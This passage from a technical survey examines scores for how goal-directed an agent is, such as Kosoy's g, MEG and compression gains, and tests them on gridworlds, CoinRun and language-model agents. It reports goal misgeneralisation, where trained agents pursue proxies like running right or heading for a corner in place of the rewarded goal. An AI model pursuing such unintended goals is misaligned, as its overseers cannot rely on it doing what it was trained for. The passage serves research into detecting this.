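Planning for a single reward in a known finite MDP takes time polynomial in the number of states and actions, so it is never the obstacle in a small environment. The difficulty comes from the number of candidate rewards and from uncertainty about the environment. Kosoy notes that optimal planning under uncertainty is intractable "in a very strong sense" if the environment contains traps, which are mistakes the agent cannot undo. This is true even when the agent considers only a few small deterministic MDPs. It remains open whether planning becomes tractable for one class of environments in which the agent can always get from any state to any other.

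An observer could replace the uncomputable prior in g with a short list of possible environments. The observer can then easily calculate the expected utility of the agent's policy by running it in each environment and averaging the results. Ruling out short policies that do as well takes much more computation. To show that a 20-bit goal gives a score of 20, the observer has to check that no policy shorter than 40 bits does as well, which means up to a trillion policy evaluations for that goal alone.

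The variant g′ replaces this search with sampling from the simplicity prior. But if only one sampled policy in 2^40 does as well as the agent, finding one takes about a trillion draws, so the computation still takes exponential time.

How much computation it takes to evaluate g is an open question, though Kosoy does not list it among her open problems about g. Her complexity measure that also penalizes running time would at least make the search finite. If the penalty is the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, a program of ℓ bits with total complexity of at most C can run for at most 2^(C−ℓ) steps. Running every such program takes about C × 2^C steps, ignoring memory and the work of simulating the environment. For C = 40, that is 44 trillion steps, which a single processor could finish in half a day. For C = 80, it is about 10^26 steps, which is infeasible. It is not known whether any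 method could be much faster than this exhaustive search for the policies that trained agents actually have.

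## Do the scores come out right on agents whose objective is known?

A fast estimator is useful only if it identifies the right goal, and testing this requires agents whose goals are already known. The reward used to train an agent is known, but the trained agent doesn't always pursue it.

### What a fair test needs

The safest way to check a score is to test it on an agent built with an explicit reward and planner. For example, if value iteration on the ten-by-ten grid produces a policy for reaching cell 37, the policy's objective is known. Trained networks are less reliable test cases. Xu and Rivera point out that checking a score against a policy's performance assumes that training makes policies goal-directed, which is the hypothesis they wanted to test.

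The agents should also vary in competence, because a useful score should rise as an agent gets better at pursuing the same goal. MacDermott and colleagues varied competence in CliffWorld by adding random moves. Copies of a network saved during training would make a harder test, because a half-trained network, like the Overcooked players, tends to repeat its mistakes.

The test also needs agents that should score low.

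| Control | Score it should get | How an estimator can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network with random weights | Near zero | It compares the agent only with random choice, and the network repeats itself |
| Agent that always moves left | Near zero | It allows rewards on the agent's own position |
| Table filled in by tossing coins | Near zero | It allows a tailor-made reward and ignores its length |
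| Agent that cannot move | Exactly zero | Its model of the environment lets the agent move |

The immobile agent comes from Rajcic and Søgaard, who imagine a stone that craves cheese. Its MEG should be zero, as it is for the mouse in a grid without cheese, so this control mainly tests whether an observer set up the calculation correctly.

If someone copies the moves of the competent agent that seeks cell 37 into a lookup table, the table behaves exactly as the agent does, so every behavioural score must be the same for both. They behave differently only in a new environment. If someone builds a wall between cells 47 and 37, the table keeps trying to move up from cell 47 for ever, while an agent that plans walks around the wall.

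### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the game so that the coin always sat against the wall at the right end. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. They trained a neural network on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still ran competently to the end and generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

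An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin on the way, so its success rate means little without a control. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. They found the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

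This small advantage could mislead a compression score. Suppose an observer records only whether the agent got the coin in each level. Encoding the record with the agent's own success rate instead of the script's saves about 0.004 bits per level, or 4 bits over a thousand levels. Over all 50,000 levels it saves 194 bits, which is more than enough to describe the reward "reach the coin". The observer would then conclude that the agent weakly prefers coins, when it may only be better at staying alive.

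A fairer control would dodge the same monsters without seeing the coin. Langosco and colleagues came closer to this by working out how often their agents would have hit an invisible coin. The agents hit the real coin more often than that, so it may have had some influence. However, Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, report that the internal state of a CoinRun agent does not seem to represent the coin at all.

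A behavioural score computed on the levels with a moved coin should therefore identify the objective as "reach the end of the level", or something close to it. Langosco and colleagues narrowed this down by letting the agent pass through the end wall. In all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, so "move right" predicts its behaviour better than "reach the wall".

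The network also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward during training. The critic's estimates were highest just to the left of the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin did not significantly change them. A network trained on a reward for coins can therefore have a critic whose estimates are highest near walls and a policy that moves right.

A goal-free model can also easily capture a rule like "move right", so an estimator might reasonably classify the CoinRun agent as a reactive system that runs right and jumps over things. Whether that classification is correct depends on how much of the agent's dodging a reactive rule can predict, which nobody seems to have measured.

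### Scripted paths instead of trained agents

That conclusion would matter for the definition of goal misgeneralisation in Langosco and colleagues, which requires that the agent earn a low reward in the new environment and that its behaviour be more probable under a mixture of goals than under a mixture of devices, as in *Agents and Devices*. If the device model described the CoinRun agent better, this well-known example of goal misgeneralisation would not meet the definition.

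Laurent Orseau, working with Langosco and colleagues, computed these probabilities for paths that the team had scripted on a 20-by-20 grid. The team did not compute them for any of its trained networks. The candidate goals were all the accessible cells, weighted equally, and the device model had the same two inputs as in *Agents and Devices*. The last column converts the differences into bits, assuming natural logarithms.

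| Scripted path | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Bits the goals save over the device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest route to the usual goal | 20.8 | 5.7 | 21.8 |
| Goal moved, shortest route to its old place | 30 | 14.1 | 22.9 |
| Goal moved, shortest route to its new place | 30.5 | 10.5 | 28.9 |
| Random moves from an unfamiliar start | 69 | 72 | −4.3 |

The scores have the right signs, since a competent walk to the wrong place counts as goal-directed and random wandering does not. But encoding 50 moves as choices made uniformly at random among four actions takes 69.3 nats, and the device model does hardly any better on the last path.

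The sizes of the scores are less informative. The first two paths came from the same rule, which takes a shortest route from a random start to a fixed cell, but the agent model needs more than twice as many nats to encode the second path as the first. The device model also needs more nats for the second path, so that path was probably longer.

The table also does not show which goal the estimator would rate most probable. Langosco and colleagues give a formula for each goal's probability given a path, but they report only the probability that the agent is pursuing some goal. That was 0.9999 for all three direct routes, so it does not distinguish the agent with the right goal from the one with the wrong goal. Computing each goal's probability would be easy on a grid with at most 400 candidates, but not in CoinRun. They say that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that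 the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. No published work seems to show any estimator identifying "reach the end" as a CoinRun agent's goal.

### Levels that pull two goals apart

Langosco and colleagues ran a maze experiment similar enough to the running grid example that we can calculate what an estimator would need. They trained an agent on mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner.

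On the ten-by-ten grid, the corner is cell 9. In temporal logic, "reach the cheese" takes 6 bits if the map marks the cheese, while "reach cell 9" takes about 13 because the formula must include the cell number. The two goals predict the same moves as long as the cheese is in the corner, so an observer with a simplicity prior would wrongly favour the cheese by about 100 to 1, however many training mazes they watched.

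Observing the agent in new mazes corrects this quickly. Suppose the observer uses an epsilon-greedy model with an error rate of 0.1, and the best move towards the corner differs from the best move towards the cheese. A move towards the corner then has a probability of 0.9 if the goal is the corner and 0.033 if it is the cheese. Each such move gives 4.75 bits of evidence for the corner, so two of them overturn the prior. It is harder to find environments where the two goals require different moves, because the observer must have thought of both goals.

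*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this. It calls the unintended goal a proxy and a particular layout of an environment a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount.

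They also prove that high training reward is not enough to identify an agent's goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and levels that distinguish the two candidate goals make up 1% of training. An agent that ignores the true goal on those levels loses at most 0.01 in average return. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible return, either goal is consistent with the result.

In their experiments, a mouse searches for cheese in mazes on a 15-by-15 grid. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then measured the return on 256 distinguishing levels. Agents trained by ordinary random sampling kept pursuing the corner until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when 2% of training levels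 had randomly placed coins.

These agents would make a better test set than CoinRun alone. At a share of 1%, ordinary training produced a mouse that heads for the corner, while methods that deliberately replay levels where the agent falls short produced one that heads for the cheese. Both were trained with the same reward and drew on the same pool of levels, so an estimator that identifies the training reward as the goal of both mice is wrong about one of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also recorded how much proxy reward each agent collected, which gives evidence of its objective beyond its failures to earn the training reward.

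Some ambiguities about an agent's goal can't be resolved until someone runs a test. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, so "yellow thing" and "line" described its goal equally well. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

### A useless key

Probing an agent's internal activations is another way to check an attributed goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* does this for the language model GPT-OSS-20B, whose task was to reach a goal square on grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. The prompt showed the whole grid as text. The researchers made ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each grid. They stopped a run when it reached 1.5 times the number of steps in the shortest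 route.

As the grids grew harder, the share of optimal moves fell, and the model's distribution of moves in each cell matched that of an optimal policy less closely. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. These changes are a useful check for any score, since one that changes when the grid is rotated is unlikely to be measuring a goal.

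The most informative tests used a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

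A compression score could show whether "collect the key" belongs in the description of the model's goal. If the model otherwise takes the two routes equally often, knowing this preference saves about 0.09 bits per run. Adding the key to a temporal-logic goal takes three more symbols, or about 11 bits. Over the 100 pairs of runs in the experiment, the saving would be only about 9 bits, so the shortest description would leave the key out. It would include the key after roughly 125 runs.

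The probes reconstructed a coarse map. A small neural network identified about 70% of cells correctly, and its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two steps on average. Accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model finished reasoning. A separate decoder, trained to predict upcoming moves, got the next move right in 66% of cases after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing, but it got all of the first five moves right in at most about 7% of cases.

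These findings show that information about the goal is present, but give weak evidence that it controls the behaviour. The researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different position, and this changed the model's moves only when they did it at every layer at once. The probes are therefore better for explaining errors than for confirming a goal.

### Ability and effort

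An estimator might pass all these tests just by ranking agents from weak to strong. The capability-adjusted measure of Everitt and colleagues helps check for this, because it gives the top score to an agent that makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor. Besides the tower task, they asked language models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and to build those towers while 20% of their actions went wrong at random. A fourth task combined the building with noisy measurement. They ran each model 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks.

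The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. That order also roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, and how often they measured a block when measuring was the whole task. Their ranking on raw performance was different. GPT-4o built a specified tower almost perfectly in isolation, but did no better than other models when building was part of a larger job, so it scored lower on goal-directedness.

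One manipulation would also work well for testing a compression score. The researchers added a line to the prompt of Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling it either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The model performed better with the encouraging line and worse with the discouraging one. Its abilities presumably stayed the same, so after the discouraging line, the goal in the prompt should save fewer bits when used to compress the model's behavior.

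The measure tests only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to be brief or to finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block twenty times. A low score may therefore mean a model is pursuing a different goal.

In both the grid study and Everitt and colleagues' study, the prompt supplies the goal, and the scores don't penalize the goal's length. The grid study adds distractors and a way to tell whether an agent has a mistaken map or lacks the goal. Everitt and colleagues add a way to distinguish low effort from low ability.

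### Trained deep agents and the length of their goals

A search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that runs a length-penalised score on trained deep agents. The nearest is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents had one training stage, and others had two with different target objects. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, in 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. The 24 included a colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to seek.

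To test whether the choices were coherent, they gave each object a single score per agent, like a chess rating. The probability of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter with 89.73% accuracy.

This is easy to turn into a rough compression gain, although Brown and Young do not do so. Listing the preferred object in each pair takes 276 bits. The scores predict 89.73% of these preferences correctly, and correcting the rest takes about 132 bits. The predictions depend only on the order of the scores, and a ranking of 24 objects takes 79 bits, so the total is 211 bits and the gain is about 65. This gain is relative to tossing a coin, however, and a simple rule for reacting to what the agent sees might achieve a similar gain.

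Agents trained in two stages still valued features of their first target after the second stage, even when the second target did not share them. Using only the latest reward as the true goal would therefore mean marking a correct estimator wrong. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines preferred the yellow gem.

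Researchers have thus carried out most steps of a fair test, but on different agents.

| Step | Agents | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate goal-seeking from random behaviour | Hand-made paths in *Agents and Devices* and scripted paths in Langosco and colleagues | The scores had the right sign |
| Vary competence under a known reward | Noisy policies in CliffWorld, by MacDermott and colleagues | The score fell with noise, but far too steeply for the known reward |
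| Include controls that should score low | Scrambled Taxi policies, by Xu and Rivera | The ratings hardly changed |
| Recover a known goal by its shortest description | Exact policies on small problems, by Shehab and colleagues | The method usually found the true reward machine |
| Check the goal in new environments | Deep agents, by Langosco and colleagues, Abdel Sadek and colleagues and Brown and Young | The goal often differed from the reward, but none of them computed a length-penalised score |

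## How closely do the computable scores follow the exact notion?

An estimator can identify an agent's goal correctly and still measure something other than g. Kosoy defines g as the length of the shortest policy that serves a goal as well as the agent does, minus the lengths of the goal and of the beliefs the observer attributes to the agent. Every computable score changes at least one part of this definition.

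### What each score counts

The last score in the table is the length of the smallest decision tree that matches the agent's return, minus the length of the reward.

| Score | Bits the observer counts | What the observer gets free | Baseline | Policy it examines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| g | Goal and beliefs together | Planner | Shortest policy that does as well | Any policy that does as well |
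| Agent posterior | Goal, mistakes | Planner, environment | Mixture of reactive rules | The agent's, in one record |
| MEG | Mistakes | Goal, planner, environment | Random choice | The agent's, averaged over episodes |
| Reward share | Goal, through the chance of drawing a suitable reward | Planner, environment | Lookup table | The agent's, in every state |
| Smallest tree minus reward | Goal | Planner, environment | Smallest tree that does as well | Any tree that does as well |

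All five scores include a planner without counting its description length. This is harmless in g because the prior is uncomputable, but in a known MDP the score depends heavily on whether competing policies are also allowed to contain the planner.

The four computable scores also leave out the length of the environment's description, which amounts to assuming that the agent's beliefs are true. Suppose an agent on the ten-by-ten grid heads for cell 37 but wrongly believes that a wall runs along row 6, with one gap at column 0. Coming from below, it walks left along row 7 to reach the gap, which is the wrong move in seven cells. Listing those cells as exceptions takes about 58 bits. Stating the false belief takes 6.6 bits, 3.3 for the row and 3.3 for the gap. Under g, the observer can attribute the belief to the agent and count its length, while the other scores treat the agent's false belief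 as a lack of competence.

Xu and Rivera compare their score with g in an appendix and describe g as roughly the complexity of the simplest utility function that describes the policy well. Under that description a simpler goal would lower the score, but Kosoy's formula subtracts the complexity, so a simpler goal raises it. Their comparison with *Agents and Devices* is more accurate. They note that uniform policy sampling roughly approximates the device mixture, which they consider more elegant.

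### An error that can go either way

The length of any program that outputs an object is an upper bound on the object's Kolmogorov complexity, since a shorter program may exist. But g is a difference between two complexities, and the difference between two upper bounds can be higher or lower than the true value. If the observer's policy program is 50 bits too long and the reward program 80 bits too long, the estimate is 30 bits too low, and swapping the two excesses makes it 30 bits too high.

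The errors can be large enough to change the sign of the score. The standard network for the simulated robot Hopper takes 2.2 million bits, while the small controller that Kresse and Lampert trained needs about 1,000 bits for its weights. Suppose the observer writes a reward for hopping in 150 characters of Python, or 1,200 bits. The goal then appears to save 2.2 million bits compared with the standard network but lose 200 bits compared with the small controller. A 60-character version of the reward would turn that loss into a gain of 520 bits.

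| What the observer does | Effect on the estimate of g |
| --- | --- |
| Misses a shorter policy that does as well | Too high |
| Gives the goal a free map that competing policies must describe | Too high |
| Writes the reward in a longer form than necessary | Too low |
| Leaves the best goal off the list of candidates | Too low |
| Accepts a competing policy that does slightly worse than the agent | Too low |

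The agent posterior has the same problem. A weak device model makes the system look more like an agent, and a short list of goals makes it look less like one.

Showing that g is small is much easier than showing that it is large, because any short program for the policy puts an upper bound on g. Showing that it is large requires a proof that no short program does as well, and Gregory Chaitin proved that any consistent set of axioms can establish such lower bounds only up to some fixed number of bits. Observers can avoid this limit by restricting the language. With decision trees, for example, they can check every smaller tree, but the resulting lower bound applies only to trees.

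### Five policies under four scores

The scores disagree even on very simple agents. Suppose an agent starts in cell 99, the bottom right corner of the ten-by-ten grid, and makes eight moves. Encoding them as random choices takes 16 bits. The table compares five policies:

- The first always moves left.
- The second is a lookup table filled in by tossing coins. It happens to say "left" in cell 99 and "right" in cell 98, so the agent shuttles between them.
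- The third takes a shortest route to cell 37, moving left twice and then up six times.
- The fourth makes the same moves as the third, but its designers set a reward of −1 for being in cell 37 after eight moves and 0 otherwise. It therefore earns the lowest possible reward.
- The fifth is the coin-toss table with a few entries changed so that it never enters cell 37. Its reward is 1 for ending anywhere else, which almost any behaviour achieves.

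The agent posterior weights all hundred cells equally as targets and uses the device model of Orseau and colleagues. MEG uses the best reward on the agent's final cell for the first three policies and the stated reward for the last two. The reward share draws +1, 0 or −1 for each cell. Entries marked "reported" come from published work, and the rest follow from the definitions.

| Policy | g | Agent posterior | MEG (bits) | Reward share (bits saved) |
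| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always left | About 0 | 53% | 16 | At least 25 |
| Coin-toss table | Near 0 (reported by Xu and Rivera, unproved) | 2% | 2.9 | 0 or less on average |
| Shortest route to cell 37 | At most the length of a short rule | 85% | 11.2 | 61 to 179 |
| Same route, with a penalty for arriving | Same as above | 85%, or 0.4% if the stated reward is the only candidate | 11.2 (sign ignored, as reported by MacDermott and colleagues) | Same as above |
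| Never enters cell 37, with a reward for ending elsewhere | Probably near 0 | 2%, or 0.5% if the stated reward is the only candidate | 0.0006 | Probably about 0 |

The agent that always moves left gets the maximum MEG because only one of the 65,536 move sequences ends in cell 91. Subtracting the 6.6 bits needed to name the cell still leaves a gain of 9.4 bits. The agent posterior is close to even because the moves take 8.8 bits to encode with the goals and 8.9 with the device model. Under g, the policy scores about zero because it can be described in a few bits.

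The reward share is the least stable of the four. One suitable reward is 1 in each of the ten cells along the left wall and 0 elsewhere, and the probability of drawing it at random is high enough to give a saving of 25 bits. If the rewards were random real numbers instead, a suitable reward would need exactly equal values in the ten wall cells, which has probability zero, so the saving would be minus infinity.

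All four scores are low for the coin-toss table, but for different reasons. The agent posterior is low because the agent shuttles between two cells, which the device model can describe as a reaction in 11.5 bits, compared with 17.3 bits using the goals. The record reveals only two of the table's hundred entries, so the table's length has no effect. Most such agents would behave similarly, because each new cell has about a one in four chance of sending the agent straight back. The 100-step random path of Orseau and colleagues was also classified as a device.

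MEG is 2.9 bits because 8,820 of the possible sequences end in the starting corner. Naming that corner takes 6.6 bits, so the compression gain is negative.

The computable scores differ most from g on the agent that most clearly has a goal, the one that takes the shortest route to its target. On an open grid, a description of its policy needs little more than the target's coordinates. These cancel against the description of the goal, so g stays small.

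**The penalised route.** An observer who can choose any reward will describe this agent as seeking cell 37. The supremum in g also selects the reward for seeking cell 37, because the designers' own reward gives a negative term. The reward share is the same as for the third policy because it depends only on the behaviour.

MEG uses the stated reward but ignores its sign, so an agent that minimises the reward scores highly only when getting such a low reward is hard. If the reward were +1 for ending in cell 37, an agent that avoided ending there would score 0.0006 bits, because nearly all sequences of moves do too.

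The capability-adjusted score of Everitt and colleagues does take the sign into account, and it has no lower limit. A random agent ends in cell 37 with probability 28/65,536, so the best possible return is only 0.0004 above the random agent's. The penalised agent would score about −2,340, where 1 is full goal-directedness.

The fifth agent is optimal, but its goal is so easy that it explains almost none of the agent's behavior. The goal rules out one action in each of the four cells next to cell 37. This shortens the 200-bit lookup table by 1.7 bits, but naming the cell takes 6.6 bits. If this were the only possible reward, the reward share would also save 1.7 bits. MacDermott and colleagues reported the same tendency in CliffWorld.

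### Where a large gain comes from

In a small, known environment, a planner, a map and a goal together form a program for the policy. A goal can therefore save many bits only if the competing policies can't use the planner or the map, or if the length of the planner and map counts toward those policies but not toward the goal.

For cell 37, the goal saves 193 bits over the lookup table. This saving comes from the first cause, since a table can't contain a planner. When the observer writes both the policy and the reward in Python, the saving is 248 bits. Python can express a planner, but a policy containing one would be longer than the simple rule, so this saving comes from the free planner.

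The map can add to the gain in the same way. A ten-by-ten grid has 180 places where a wall could separate two cells. If a fair coin toss decides each wall, describing the map takes 180 bits. A description of the policy that had to include the map would be up to 180 bits longer than a description of the goal decoded with the map already given, even if the agent and its goal stayed the same.

For a compression gain to mean the same as g, the observer would have to describe the policy and the reward in the same general-purpose language, with equal access to the map. The length of the reward would have to include any labels and features, and the agent's beliefs would have to count too. The baseline would have to be the shortest policy that performs as well as the agent, whether or not it reproduces the agent's mistakes.

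In a known environment, the score could never exceed the planner's length unless the observer also counted computing time. Suppose each doubling of running time adds one bit. Value iteration takes 40 million updates on a grid of 10,000 cells, so running time adds about 25 bits to the complexity of a policy that includes the planner. On that grid, any goal could then save at most the planner's length plus about 25 bits, however goal-directed the agent is. Chess has around 10^44 legal positions, and a planner that visited each of them once would add about 146 bits. Even with this correction, small gridworlds are poorly suited to finding large values of g.

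In Kosoy's version of this penalty, each term for time or memory has its own adjustable weight, so the correction gives the observer more choices to make.

### A defect, or part of attributing goals

One response is to treat these choices as sources of error that matter less as the agent's score grows. The constant that separates two reference languages matters a great deal when the score is 20 bits and very little when it is a million bits. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy hopes that inferred utility functions also become more stable as the score grows.

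Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue instead that the dependence is part of what agency is. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts its behaviour to what it senses. They argue that an observer can judge each of these properties only relative to prior commitments, which together they call a reference frame. Their example for goals is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. An observer can call this its goal, much as MEG can give the maximum score to an agent that always moves left. Ruling out such goals requires an extra principle, such as Occam's razor or maximum entropy, and on their view choosing that principle means choosing a frame.

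Compression scores depend on where the observer draws the boundary between agent and environment. Abel and colleagues describe a learning algorithm that processes its observations with a neural network. An observer could count the whole network as the agent, or only its last few layers. Suppose the early layers of a network on the grid compute the direction of cell 37. If the observer treats those layers as part of the environment, the remaining agent receives one of eight directions and needs a lookup table of only 16 bits instead of 200. Most of the compression gain disappears, although the machine's behavior is the same.

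Other researchers also accept that whether a system is goal-directed depends on the observer. Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative and say the verdict depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently they can apply each kind of explanation. McGregor and colleagues consider it a strength that their framework, set out formally in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, allows several attributions for one system. Rajcic and Søgaard deny that goal-directedness scores can be objective.

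McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality, in which an agent only has to be the best within a limited class of policies, could show which attributions are better. This is close to g, which measures how long a policy must be to match the agent. But limiting the class isn't enough, because an environment that makes one policy uniquely optimal among all policies also makes it uniquely optimal in any smaller class that contains it. The observer still has to count the length of the goal and the environment to exclude contrived attributions.

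Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of reference frames and a proof for later. They also call the choice of reference point arbitrary, which seems too strong for some of the choices here. Two observers who disagree about where the agent ends are asking about different systems, so their scores can both be right. But if they differ only in whether they draw random rewards from three values or from a continuous range, they are asking the same question about the same system. When one finds that "always left" saves at least 25 bits and the other finds that the policy is impossible under any reward they could draw, the difference is a defect in the score.

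How to choose a frame remains an open question. Following Dennett, Abel and colleagues suggest that an observer might choose one by its predictive or explanatory power. Code length is a natural measure of predictive power, so a compression score could help the observer choose between frames that describe the same behaviour. The observer would still need to fix a language for measuring code length.
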